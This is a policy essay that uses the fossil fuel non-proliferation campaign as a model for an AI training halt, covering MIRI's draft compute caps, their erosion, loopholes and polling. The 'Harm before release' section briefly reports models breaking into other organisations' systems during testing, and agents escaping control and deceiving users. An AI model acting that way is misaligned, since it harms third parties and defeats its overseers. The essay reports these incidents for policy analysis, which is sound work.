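The case for phasing out fossil fuels rests on the claim that existing fields and mines already hold too much fuel. The equivalent claim for AI would be that existing models are already too dangerous. MIRI's researchers did not think so in August 2025, so their draft does not call for a phase-out and presents continued use under inspection as a reason for countries to join. It does limit further training of existing models, to keep developers from making them much stronger.

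That judgement is more than a year old, and the draft would protect whatever models existed on the day it took effect. Mythos, which Anthropic withheld over its skill at cyberattacks, would count as an existing model, and Anthropic could presumably keep running it under inspection. A government might reasonably want to withdraw Mythos and keep ordinary chatbots. In that case the developer would have to stop offering the model, customers would need time to switch, and the owners would have to delete the weights.

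One of the campaign's older briefings, *Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*, proposed phasing out "existing stockpiles" of fossil fuels as well as production. A stockpile of coal stays in one place and shrinks as people burn it, but anyone who has downloaded an openly published model can copy it indefinitely. MIRI accepts that governments could not stop people from using such models. Inspectors could look for banned models on declared clusters, but MIRI is unsure how well anyone can monitor inference. A phase-out would work best for models whose weights had never been released or stolen.

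Oilfields also run dry, so a ban on new ones eventually ends production even without a phase-out. Models do not wear out, but the chips they run on last only a few years. MIRI's draft would allow the Executive Council to cap annual chip production at roughly the number needed to replace old chips and expand a little. If the cap were zero, the world's AI capacity would decline much like an ageing oilfield's output, and governments could reserve the remaining chips for uses such as hospitals. MIRI considered ending chip production and destroying existing chips, which would give other countries more time to react if someone broke the treaty, but decided that too many benefits would be lost as long as inspectors could track the chips.

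This looks like the right decision for a campaign that needs public support. Climate campaigners can offer electric cars and solar power to people who give up fossil fuels, but the AI tools that people use at work have no obvious substitute. The AI version of this pillar should probably cover particular dangerous models and leave the rest in use.

### Who would be owed a transition

An AI halt would put far fewer people out of work than ending coal would. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. These workers are well paid and could find other jobs, so fairness is a weak reason to help them. Security is a better reason, since somebody might otherwise hire them for a secret project. MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists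 in peaceful work.

Investors would lose more. Companies have built data centres expecting to train and sell stronger models, and MIRI concedes that its treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. If the American government took their chips, it would have to pay compensation under the constitution. Owners who kept their chips but lost the right to train large models would probably have a harder time claiming any. Some would have debts that they had expected to repay from the next model, the closest equivalent to an oil-producing country's foreign debt. Giving these companies public money would be hard to defend, but without it they would fight a halt much harder.

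The countries that had hoped to catch up have the best claim to support, and most resemble the poorer producers in the treaty bloc. MIRI offers them supervised access to chips and existing AI, similar to the peaceful-use bargain in the nuclear treaty. Yet permission to buy chips does little for a government that lacks the money or electricity to run them. An AI transition fund could pay for computing power in these countries with a tax on the developers whose position the halt protects, as Newell and his co-authors would tax fossil fuel profits.

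Workers who lose their jobs to existing models would gain little from any of this, because those models would stay in use. People who might have benefited from stronger models, for instance through a new medicine, would have no substitute except the specialised systems that MIRI would exempt. It is hard to see how a fund could compensate them, since nobody would know who they were.

### A buyers-sellers club for AI

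A small group of states could start an AI buyers-sellers club without waiting for the United States or China. Member governments would agree to buy AI services only from developers that had promised not to train models above a compute threshold. Developers would publish that promise and sign contracts that let inspectors audit their chip inventories and records of training runs. In return, they would get long contracts at an agreed price. A developer that broke its promise would lose every member's business at once.

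Whether the promise held would depend largely on the club's size. Call the share of a developer's revenue that comes from club members *s*, and let *g* be the proportion by which a stronger model would raise its revenue from everyone else. If the developer keeps its promise, its revenue stays at 1. If it breaks the promise, it loses the members and earns (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) from the rest. Keeping the promise therefore pays when

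*s* > *g* / (1 + *g*).

If a stronger model would bring in 30% more revenue from non-members, the club has to provide at least 23% of the developer's revenue. But other developers would keep improving their models, and a developer that stood still would lose some of its non-member customers to them. If it lost half of them, the club would have to provide at least 44%. These figures are illustrative and leave out the savings from not training the next model, which could be large and would lower both thresholds.

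Government purchases alone are unlikely to reach 44% of a leading developer's revenue. The club would have to cover private companies in member countries too, which would turn a rule about public purchasing into a trade restriction that businesses would resent. The countries now in the treaty bloc would probably still be too small a market. A club with several large, rich economies might be big enough, but companies there would be the most worried about falling behind foreign competitors.

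Importers in a fossil fuel club give up no quality, because a barrel of oil from a member is as useful as any other. Buyers in an AI club would give up more each year, as the models they could buy fell further behind the best available. Defence ministries would probably be the first to ask for an exemption, since a government that could not buy the strongest models might worry about cyberattacks from one that could. The club could respond by raising its threshold from time to time, but then it would only slow frontier scaling.

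The first developers to join would probably be those that had already fallen behind and had no plans to train a frontier model. The contracts would pay them for giving up almost nothing. The club would look successful but change little, much as the treaty bloc has grown mainly through governments that extract little fuel. Members could reduce this problem by paying more to developers that had recently trained a model near the threshold and then stopped. Voters might object to paying extra to the companies that had come closest to the danger, but those are the companies whose promises would make a difference.

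## Where new expansion ends and existing use begins

A treaty against expansion and a club that buys only from developers under a limit both need a definition of expansion that an official can apply to a particular project. In principle, expansion means opening new production rather than running what already exists, but companies keep proposing projects that are partly both, such as a new well beside an old platform or another round of training for an old model.

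### Licences, approvals and extensions

An oil company needs government permission at several points. It first gets a licence to search an area. If it finds oil, it must then get a development plan approved. Once the field is producing, the company may want to drill more wells or connect a neighbouring deposit to the same platform. Similarly, a coal company may want to dig further along a seam. A government can refuse at any of these points, but a ban on new licences does not cover fields that companies already have licences for.

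In 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the boundary at field approval. Its *Net Zero by 2050* modelled a path to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 that needed no oil or gas fields beyond those already approved in 2021, and no new coal mines or extensions of old ones. The finding depends on oil demand falling by more than 4% a year, close to the 4.5% annual fall in output from existing fields if companies keep investing in them. Without that investment, output falls by more than 8% a year. The IEA therefore treated extra drilling in a producing oilfield as maintenance and extending a coal mine as expansion.

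Britain drew the line at new licences. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised not to issue licences to explore new fields and said it would honour existing ones. The ban did not cover Rosebank, a large oilfield west of Shetland, because its owners already had a licence. The previous government had approved the field in 2023, so it counts as expansion under the IEA's definition but not under Britain's.

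In November 2025 the government's North Sea Future Plan kept the ban but offered certificates for limited production on or near existing fields, if this involved no new exploration. There is a case for this because the platforms, pipelines and workers are already there. But the sunk-cost argument against new mines applies here too. Oil that needs no new platform is cheap to extract, so a carbon tax is unlikely to stop it later. The Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign would presumably count these wells as expansion.

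### Four possible lines for AI

The most natural rule for AI would forbid models that can do particular dangerous things, such as automating AI research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers say they would prefer such a rule but set it aside because developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

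Some proposals rely on judgements of risk anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Cass-Beggs and others with two levels. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international laboratory could develop models, and above an "unacceptable" level nobody could until adequate safeguards existed. Bilge's proposal sets the same two steps at 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector could tell whether a training run had passed Bilge's limits, whereas governments would argue about what risk is tolerable every time a company wanted to train a model.

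A ban on superintelligence is easier to explain to the public, but its supporters define superintelligence differently. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill against systems that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A system that surpassed human cognition but shut down when told to might be legal under that definition, though probably not under MIRI's, which depends on whether a system could destroy humanity.

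MIRI cites the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for banning a technology in advance. That protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Banning a purpose works well for weapons that nobody builds by accident, but a developer could build a superintelligence while trying to make a better office assistant. A ban on superintelligence therefore also needs a rule about earlier steps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes forbidding human-level AI and superintelligence outright and capping the computation that goes into any model.

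A third possibility is to limit total computing power, whatever people use it for. Inspectors could then count chips without deciding which uses are training. But the limit would ration ordinary use, since a chip used to answer a doctor's questions would count the same as one used in a training run. It would also let a developer put its whole allowance into one very large run, so frontier scaling could continue.

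Training compute avoids some of these problems. Developers must plan a run before starting it, so they can declare its size in advance, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. MIRI's researchers chose training compute as the best available proxy for capability, and their draft contains the most detailed compute limit.

### The numbers in MIRI's draft

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
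| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | No further training of existing models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run and need inspectors' approval |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

The top limit is slightly below the training compute developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI expected models trained below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted some margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. According to MIRI, about 30 of them were above 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 was the first to pass that level.

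MIRI's draft is stricter than the IEA's line, which would let companies finish whatever they had already started. The draft would forbid new models as large as many that people already use. The researchers cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of existing ships. But AI developers could keep their existing models, so a company that had trained a large one before the treaty would have a lasting advantage over newcomers.

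The lower limit, 10²² FLOP, is meant to leave hobbyists and small laboratories alone. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a declared facility, would take about a week to reach it and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Models trained with 10²² FLOP had appeared harmless. For larger training runs, developers would hand over their code and an estimate of the computation needed, give inspectors supervised access to the training data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing.

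The draft would also let the technical body that runs the agreement allow developers of medical tools or self-driving cars to exceed 10²⁴ under supervision. That seems sensible, but it brings back some of the arguments about purpose that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. Many AI companies could plausibly claim that a new model is for medical use only, which an oil company can't do for a new field.

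### How a fixed limit erodes

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If *C* is the cap and *g* is the factor by which algorithms improve each year, a run at the cap after *t* years achieves what would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ at the start. MIRI's draft uses an estimate of *g* = 3. At that rate, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is 27 times the cap.

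Governments would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to keep models from becoming more capable. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in 27 days, so small clusters that were harmless at the start could then train a model that once required all the compute the cap allowed.

Improvement may also be much faster than this. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found that the computation they needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, though it calls this method "quite unreliable" because so few models were available. The table applies some of these rates to MIRI's limits.

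| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | FLOP needed at the start to match a 10²⁴ run three years later | Time until a 10²² run matches a 10²⁴ run from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Lowest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3× | MIRI's draft; lowest estimate in Barnett | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
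| 60× | Highest estimate in Barnett | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

The last row is hard to believe as a steady rate, and it may partly reflect differences in how researchers measure progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training algorithms give about a threefold gain each year, and cites an informal Anthropic estimate that further training adds another threefold. Together these give about a ninefold gain each year, close to the table's median. After three years at that rate, a permitted run would match one that took about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

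There is some evidence, however, that a world of smaller runs might also improve more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, roughly 2.7-fold a year. At very small scales, the newer paper's figure could be only 20-fold for the whole decade, slower than the improvement in hardware. But those runs use around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred million times less than MIRI's cap, so the finding is weak evidence about runs just under the cap.

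The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the move from older networks to the transformer that nearly all language models now use. Such sudden progress is hard to regulate by lowering the cap a little each year, because the cap might be needlessly strict for several years and then suddenly far too loose. MIRI also worries about sudden progress, since steady progress would at least give inspectors some warning.

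Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall about 59-fold in three years.

The drafts deal with erosion by allowing the limit to be revised, and MIRI's would also restrict the research that causes it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have members review the limit at least once a year. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change it immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Without the research restrictions, even an annual review would always lag behind algorithmic progress. The margin between the cap and DeepSeek-V3 was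 about threefold, so at MIRI's rate that progress would have used it up by August 2026, before any government had adopted the cap.

Fossil fuel negotiators face this problem much less. Better drilling can get more oil out of an old field, but a barrel will contain about as much carbon in 2040 as it does now, and what counts as a new field won't change. An AI campaign that won a limit of 10²⁴ would have to ask every year for a lower one, from governments that might feel they had already conceded enough.

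### Hard cases

Further training of an old model is the closest equivalent to drilling a new well beside an old platform. MIRI's draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and caps it at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. The small-cluster rule protects this limit poorly, because sixteen H100s would reach it in about 73 days but would need two years to reach the main cap. The limit also applies to each run, so a developer might split a long training programme into several shorter runs. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but a lifetime limit for each model would be safer.

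Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computation, and its training run might stay under 10²² FLOP. The large model writes the answers through inference, which the draft allows. Oil has no equivalent, because burning a barrel does not help to produce another. Since the small model is usually weaker than the large one, one could reasonably count it as existing use, but it spreads ability to computers that nobody monitors. Negotiators could add the computation spent on writing the answers to the small model's total, though inspectors would then need to know where all its training data came from.

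Running the same model for longer counts as use under the draft, even though reasoning models gain some ability that way. Barnett points out that a dangerous gain might take so much computing power that only the large data centres already under inspection could achieve it. That would limit the risk until someone found a way to achieve the same gain with fewer chips.

When a cluster both trains models and serves customers, inspectors need a way to tell the two activities apart. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text from If Anyone Builds It, would slow the connections between chips and let inspectors limit how fast the chips calculate or read memory. These limits separate training from serving only crudely, because when developers train a model on problems that a computer can mark, much of the computing goes on running the model, much as it does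 when serving customers. MIRI thinks that security features built into chips could eventually allow remote monitoring, but that robust ones are probably two to five years away. Until then, a stricter treaty could require separate buildings for training and serving. Companies would object, because they could no longer move chips between the two as demand changed.

A developer might also split one large training run across many small clusters, each below the limit for registration. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic that such training produces, although a competent government could probably disguise that traffic.

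These cases suggest that the line for AI should include at least a cap on the computation that goes into any model over its lifetime and a rule allowing inspectors to examine inference on the most capable models. The inspection rule weakens the promise to leave existing use alone, but it would make no practical difference to most users, since inspectors don't need to examine uses such as help with a school essay.

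### Harm before release

In 2026 leading developers disclosed that models had got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. Some of these models were not yet on sale. Common Dreams also mentions reports of AI agents escaping human control and deceiving users.

These incidents strengthen the case for drawing the line at training. Most of the climate damage from oil comes when somebody burns it, so an untouched oilfield does little harm. But with AI, a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed harm that had already happened. The incidents also make the danger less hypothetical for politicians who struggle to take talk of extinction seriously.

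They are weaker evidence for a compute cap in particular. The models did the damage while they were running, with access to tools and networks, and better isolation might have prevented it with far less disruption than a halt. The developers themselves reported most of the cases, so it is hard to know how many others there were or how often similar tests passed without trouble. The harm so far has also been limited to hacking, which is serious but far short of the catastrophe MIRI fears.

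A halt on new training would also leave the models in these incidents in use, so anyone who finds them unacceptably dangerous has a reason to want them withdrawn, or at least restricted in what they can connect to.

### Whether people object to building or to using

The fossil fuel campaign asks people to condemn new oilfields while they still drive to work. Driving releases carbon, but the campaign can ask this because most drivers have little choice. If advocates of a halt are right, AI users are in a better position, because the main danger comes from models that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes roughly this view. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low", though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

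The weak point in this distinction is that existing use helps fund expansion. Subscriptions to today's models help pay for the next training run, so a subscriber who thinks frontier scaling is wrong is still funding it. A driver who opposes new drilling has the same problem when buying fuel. Both can fairly reply that their payment makes almost no difference and that stopping the companies is a job for governments.

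Polls show wide support for limits on building AI, though the level of support depends on the question. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the results can't show which part people supported. Later that month, Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence alone, defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it.

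Support for pausing AI development falls when people can choose something milder. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, when offered four answers about what American AI companies should do, only 30% of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Many supporters of a pause would probably settle for a slower pace, which is a much weaker demand than no new expansion.

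Everyday AI is less popular than the comparison with driving would suggest. Quinnipiac comes closest to asking the same people about both building and using AI, and 53% of respondents expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In its earlier March poll of 1,397 adults, 55% said the same, up from 44% a year before. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reported that the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% over that year. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters in February and March, 47% found AI useful in daily life.

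In an autumn poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is nearer to what a campaign would hope for, because people who see a benefit to themselves and harm to society might well accept a limit that lets them keep what they have. Republicans were much more positive than Democrats about AI in their own lives, yet 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar bill, so dislike of new development seems to cross party lines more easily than dislike of AI tools.

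Ordinary use of AI is common but only partly accepted, and people may object to existing uses as well as the expansion that campaigners want to stop. About two-thirds of the people in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres, which train new models and also run old ones. A campaign could gain support from these opponents, but they might want less AI of every kind. All of these polls are American, so they don't measure opinion in the smaller countries that might start a campaign like Vanuatu's.

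Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. A ban on larger training runs would do little to stop people from misusing existing models, so a campaign that promised to leave those models alone would neglect the danger that most respondents found more worrying.

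## Measuring planned production against a safe limit

After defining expansion, campaigners can add up how much of it governments plan and compare the total with a climate limit. Researchers have done this for coal, oil and gas since 2019 in the Production Gap Report. The Stockholm Environment Institute, Climate Analytics and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) published the fifth and latest edition in September 2025. According to IISD's *Governments’ Fossil Fuel Production Plans Continue to Steer World Further From Paris* (2025), the researchers modelled the report on the UN's yearly Emissions Gap Report, which compares emissions pledges with the same climate goals.

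The 2025 edition covers 20 countries that produce about 80% of the world's fossil fuels. Seventeen of them plan to increase production of at least one fuel by 2030.

### How the researchers calculate the gap

The Production Gap Report starts with whatever plans each government has published. The 2025 edition uses plans available in August of that year and follows the 2023 method (Stockholm Environment Institute, *About This Report*, 2025). For the 2023 edition, the American figures came from an official energy outlook and the Saudi figures from a prospectus that the state oil company Aramco had written for investors (Stockholm Environment Institute, *Online Appendix to the 2023 Production Gap Report*, 2023). China publishes no official projections, so the researchers used outlooks from two of its state oil companies.

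Next they convert all the figures into the same unit of energy and scale them up to cover the rest of the world. Nine countries had published coal plans in 2023, and the IEA expected those nine to mine 91% of the world's coal in 2030, so dividing their combined plans by 0.91 gives a world total. They use the IEA's projections to extend forecasts that stop before 2050.

The climate limit comes from computer models of the energy system. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had gathered 97 scenarios with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C in 2100 after little or no overshoot. The researchers kept 36 of these, and 64 of the 310 scenarios for 2 °C. They used the median production of each fuel in the remaining scenarios as the limit.

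Finally, they convert the fuels into emissions so that they can add them together. A unit of energy from coal causes about 1.7 times as much greenhouse gas as one from natural gas. The production gap is the difference between planned and consistent production, given as a percentage of consistent production:

gap = (planned − consistent) / consistent

A gap of 120% therefore means that governments plan to produce 2.2 times the amount consistent with 1.5 °C. On the web page introducing *The Production Gap Report 2025*, Broekhoff, Ghosh and Burton (2025) write in one place that governments plan "120% the volume" consistent with 1.5 °C, which would be only 20% too much. Their caption has the correct wording, "120% more".

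The table shows the 2030 figures. The 1.5 °C gaps for each fuel come from the Stockholm Environment Institute's *2025 Report* (2025), and the rest come from the excerpts in Climate & Capitalism's *1.5º out of reach* (2025).

| Fuel | Gap for 1.5 °C | Planned output as a multiple of the consistent level | Gap for 2 °C | Planned output as a multiple of the consistent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 500% | 6.0 | 330% | 4.3 |
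| Oil | 31% | 1.3 | 16% | 1.2 |
| Gas | 92% | 1.9 | 33% | 1.3 |
| All three | over 120% | 2.2 | 77% | 1.8 |

Two years earlier the combined gaps were 110% and 69%. Plans for more coal and gas account for the increase.

### Weak points in the method

The production level consistent with the limit depends on how much carbon dioxide people later remove from the air. A model that assumes a lot of removal allows more coal and oil now. The researchers therefore discarded scenarios that removed more than 5 billion tonnes a year around mid-century by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. They also limited tree planting and the total carbon dioxide stored underground.

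These limits are generous compared with current removal. Julia Pongratz, who co-wrote the latest Global Carbon Budget, told dpa-AFX (*Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, 2026) that new removal methods offset only about 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions in a year. That is roughly 2 million tonnes, so a scenario close to the 5-billion limit assumes removal will grow more than 2,000-fold. If removal falls short, the real gap is larger than the published one.

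The low figure for oil also depends on assumptions about coal. The oil gap narrowed in the 2023 edition mainly because the newer scenarios phased out coal much faster, which left more room for oil. An oil company that cites the 31% as a sign that its industry is nearly on track is assuming that governments will close coal mines faster than any of them plans to.

Countries' production may also differ from their stated plans. Mexico's long-term forecasts dated from 2018 and no longer matched its output, so the researchers applied the forecast rates of change to its 2021 production. For Canada they chose a scenario in which it meets its net-zero target, and the Chinese outlooks assume that China meets its own. If either country misses its target, the method has probably understated its production. Plans can turn out too high, since companies cancel projects when prices fall.

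Governments have no standard way of reporting plans. The method also changed in the 2023 edition, when the researchers added four countries and used a new set of IPCC scenarios, so they advise only broad comparisons with 2021. The comparison between 2023 and 2025 is more reliable because the method stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that the 1.5 °C level is probably out of reach. The report's summary says production in 2030 will likely exceed it even if governments act immediately. The UN Environment Programme now considers a sizeable overshoot of 1.5 °C unavoidable, according to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026). The 1.5 °C gap still shows how far plans have departed from the goal, but the 2 °C gap is becoming more practical for setting targets.

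The report also compares planned production with the same countries' climate pledges, which avoids most of the arguments about models. Planned production is 35% higher than the pledges imply in 2030 and 141% higher in 2050. A government can dispute how much carbon removal models should assume, but it will find it harder to explain why its energy ministry plans for more oil than its climate pledge allows.

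### The carbon budget

Researchers can compare planned fossil fuel production with a safe limit because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. It makes little difference who emitted it or when. Scientists can therefore estimate a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given level.

According to Portfolio, the Global Carbon Budget published in November 2026 puts the remaining budget from the start of 2027 at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, 510 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,035 billion for 2 °C. Total emissions in 2026 will be about 43.3 billion tonnes, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), so at that rate the three budgets would last about 3.5, 12 and 24 years.

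*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) gives a smaller budget for 1.5 °C, 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. A year of emissions would have reduced that to less than 90 billion by the start of 2027, which is below the estimate of 150 billion tonnes by about a year and a half of emissions. The paper also allows a rough check that does not use a budget. It estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025 and was adding 0.27 °C per decade. At that pace, warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2030, much as the budget of 150 billion tonnes implies.

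### The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels

The Production Gap Report gives a world total, but an official deciding on a particular mine needs data on that mine. In September 2022, Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies how the move away from fossil fuels affects investors, launched the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels with data from Global Energy Monitor. The treaty campaign had paid for the early work. Carbon Tracker's *Global Registry of Fossil Fuels* describes a free database of more than 50,000 fields in 89 countries, which account for 75% of world production. The registry lists reserves and output for individual projects and converts them into emissions. Fortune (2022) reported that detailed data had previously been available mostly from private sellers, while the IEA's public data concentrated on demand.

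According to IREI, the first results showed that extracting and burning the world's reserves would release more than 3.5 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases. That is over three times the present carbon budget for 2 °C, although the comparison is inexact because the first figure includes methane.

Single projects look small next to the carbon budget. IISD counted 74 oil and gas exploration licences awarded by the United States in April 2026. It estimated that burning everything they might yield would emit 35.5 million tonnes, which is about 0.02% of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C. A minister can truthfully say that one more licence hardly matters, so campaigners need to respond with the total for all planned production.

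The registry's data are less reliable than the number of fields suggests. Reserve figures are judgements about geology and prices, as Carbon Tracker's *About the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels* explains, and no verified worldwide source exists. Many governments know only what companies have told them. To deal with this, the registry shows where each number came from, lists conflicting sources side by side, and gives emissions as ranges. The treaty's own registry could improve on this one by requiring governments to report.

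### Adding up the plans for AI

Nobody seems to have published a production gap for AI, so the version here is a reconstruction. Companies make most frontier AI plans and announce them mainly to impress investors and customers. The table shows what a researcher could collect.

| What to count | Where the figures come from | What is public and what is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Accounts and forecasts of companies with publicly traded shares | Totals are public; the share spent on AI training is not |
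| Chips | Chipmakers' accounts | Revenue is public; the number of chips each developer has is mostly estimated |
| Data centres | Announcements, building permits, satellite images | Planned electricity capacity is often public; the chips inside are estimated |
| Training runs | A few disclosures by developers | Nearly all estimated, usually after the model's release |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles much of this information. It estimates the size of training runs from clues such as the developer's hardware and the model's performance, and it tracks the construction of large data centres. Its database is probably the closest thing AI has to the fossil fuel registry.

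The figures become less reliable as they get closer to what a treaty would limit. Companies disclose how much they will spend next year because investors insist on it, but they have little reason to disclose the size of their next training run, which competitors would like to know. A new data centre may train models, serve customers or run the small experiments that come before a large training run, whereas nearly all of an oilfield's planned output will be burned as fuel.

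Oil and gas companies already tell their governments what they expect to produce. Until an AI treaty requires developers to declare their planned large training runs, researchers will have to infer those plans from data center construction.

### What could serve as the limit

AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget. The relation between computing power and a model's abilities keeps changing as algorithms improve, and experts disagree about which abilities would be dangerous and how likely disaster would be. Governments have not agreed on a goal for AI either, whereas the Paris Agreement set a temperature goal that climate modellers could work from.

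Carbon dioxide also accumulates, whereas the danger that MIRI describes depends mainly on the size of single training runs. A thousand runs of 10²⁴ FLOP use as much computing power as one run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but MIRI would expect the large run to produce a far more dangerous model. Adding up all planned computing power would therefore be misleading. It would be better to estimate the largest planned run and count how many planned runs would exceed a limit.

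A cap from a draft treaty, such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, is the easiest limit to use. Anybody can compare a training run with it and see which plans would have to stop. But the campaign would measure companies against a number that its own side had chosen. The climate researchers also chose which scenarios to discard, but other scientists had built the models, and governments had endorsed the goal. MIRI's cap reflects the judgement of a few researchers at one institute who already favoured a halt. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved, so the gap between it and companies' plans would grow even if those plans stayed the same.

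A limit defined by a capability, such as the ability to automate AI research, would track the danger more closely. Several developers have published safety policies naming capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. Researchers could compare companies' plans with these policies, much as the Production Gap Report compares governments' plans with their pledges. This might embarrass companies more than a comparison with an outside limit would. But the comparison would depend on forecasts of capabilities, which even developers cannot make reliably, and companies could rewrite their policies.

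The last possibility is to limit how fast training runs may grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, as MIRI's draft assumes, then effective computing power grows about 13.5-fold a year, taking 4.5 as the growth in compute. Suppose a treaty let the largest run only double each year. Effective computing power would then grow sixfold a year, and the time needed to reach any given level would increase by a factor of

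ln 13.5 / ln 6 ≈ 1.45.

A growth limit does not require anybody to say where the danger begins, but frontier scaling would continue under it. Developers would take nearly six years to reach what they would otherwise have reached in four.

### One data centre compared with a cap

A rough calculation for a single site shows how much depends on the limit. In 2025 the company Crusoe announced that a data centre campus it was building in Abilene, Texas for use by OpenAI would have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The rest of the calculation uses estimates.

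An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling roughly double this to 1,400 watts. A site of 1.2 gigawatts could therefore run about 860,000 of them. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, and developers might achieve a third of that in a long training run. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the whole site could perform

860,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × ⅓ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

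This is about 2,200 times MIRI's cap, and the site could reach the cap in roughly an hour. A developer using a tenth of the site would still use more than 200 times the cap. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the true capacity is probably higher.

No plausible error in these estimates would bring the site under MIRI's cap. A cap of 10²⁴ would make most of the computing power at such a site useless for training new general models, which suggests that it would do more than slow the industry a little.

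The calculation does not show that OpenAI plans a run of this size, or that such a run would be dangerous. The site's capacity is only an upper limit on what the company could do there, and it may use most of the chips for other work. The multiple of 2,200 is also not directly comparable to the Production Gap Report's 2.2, though it sounds far more alarming. Scientists can roughly estimate how much warming the extra fossil fuel would cause, whereas nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a training run is 2,200 times larger.

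The choice of limit also matters far more for AI than for fossil fuels. Planned fossil fuel production is 2.2 times the level consistent with 1.5 °C of warming and about 1.8 times the level consistent with 2 °C. Bilge's proposal contains two limits that differ by a factor of 250, and the site would reach 22,000 times the lower one and about 90 times the higher one. Someone who thought danger began at 10²⁸ FLOP would find no gap.

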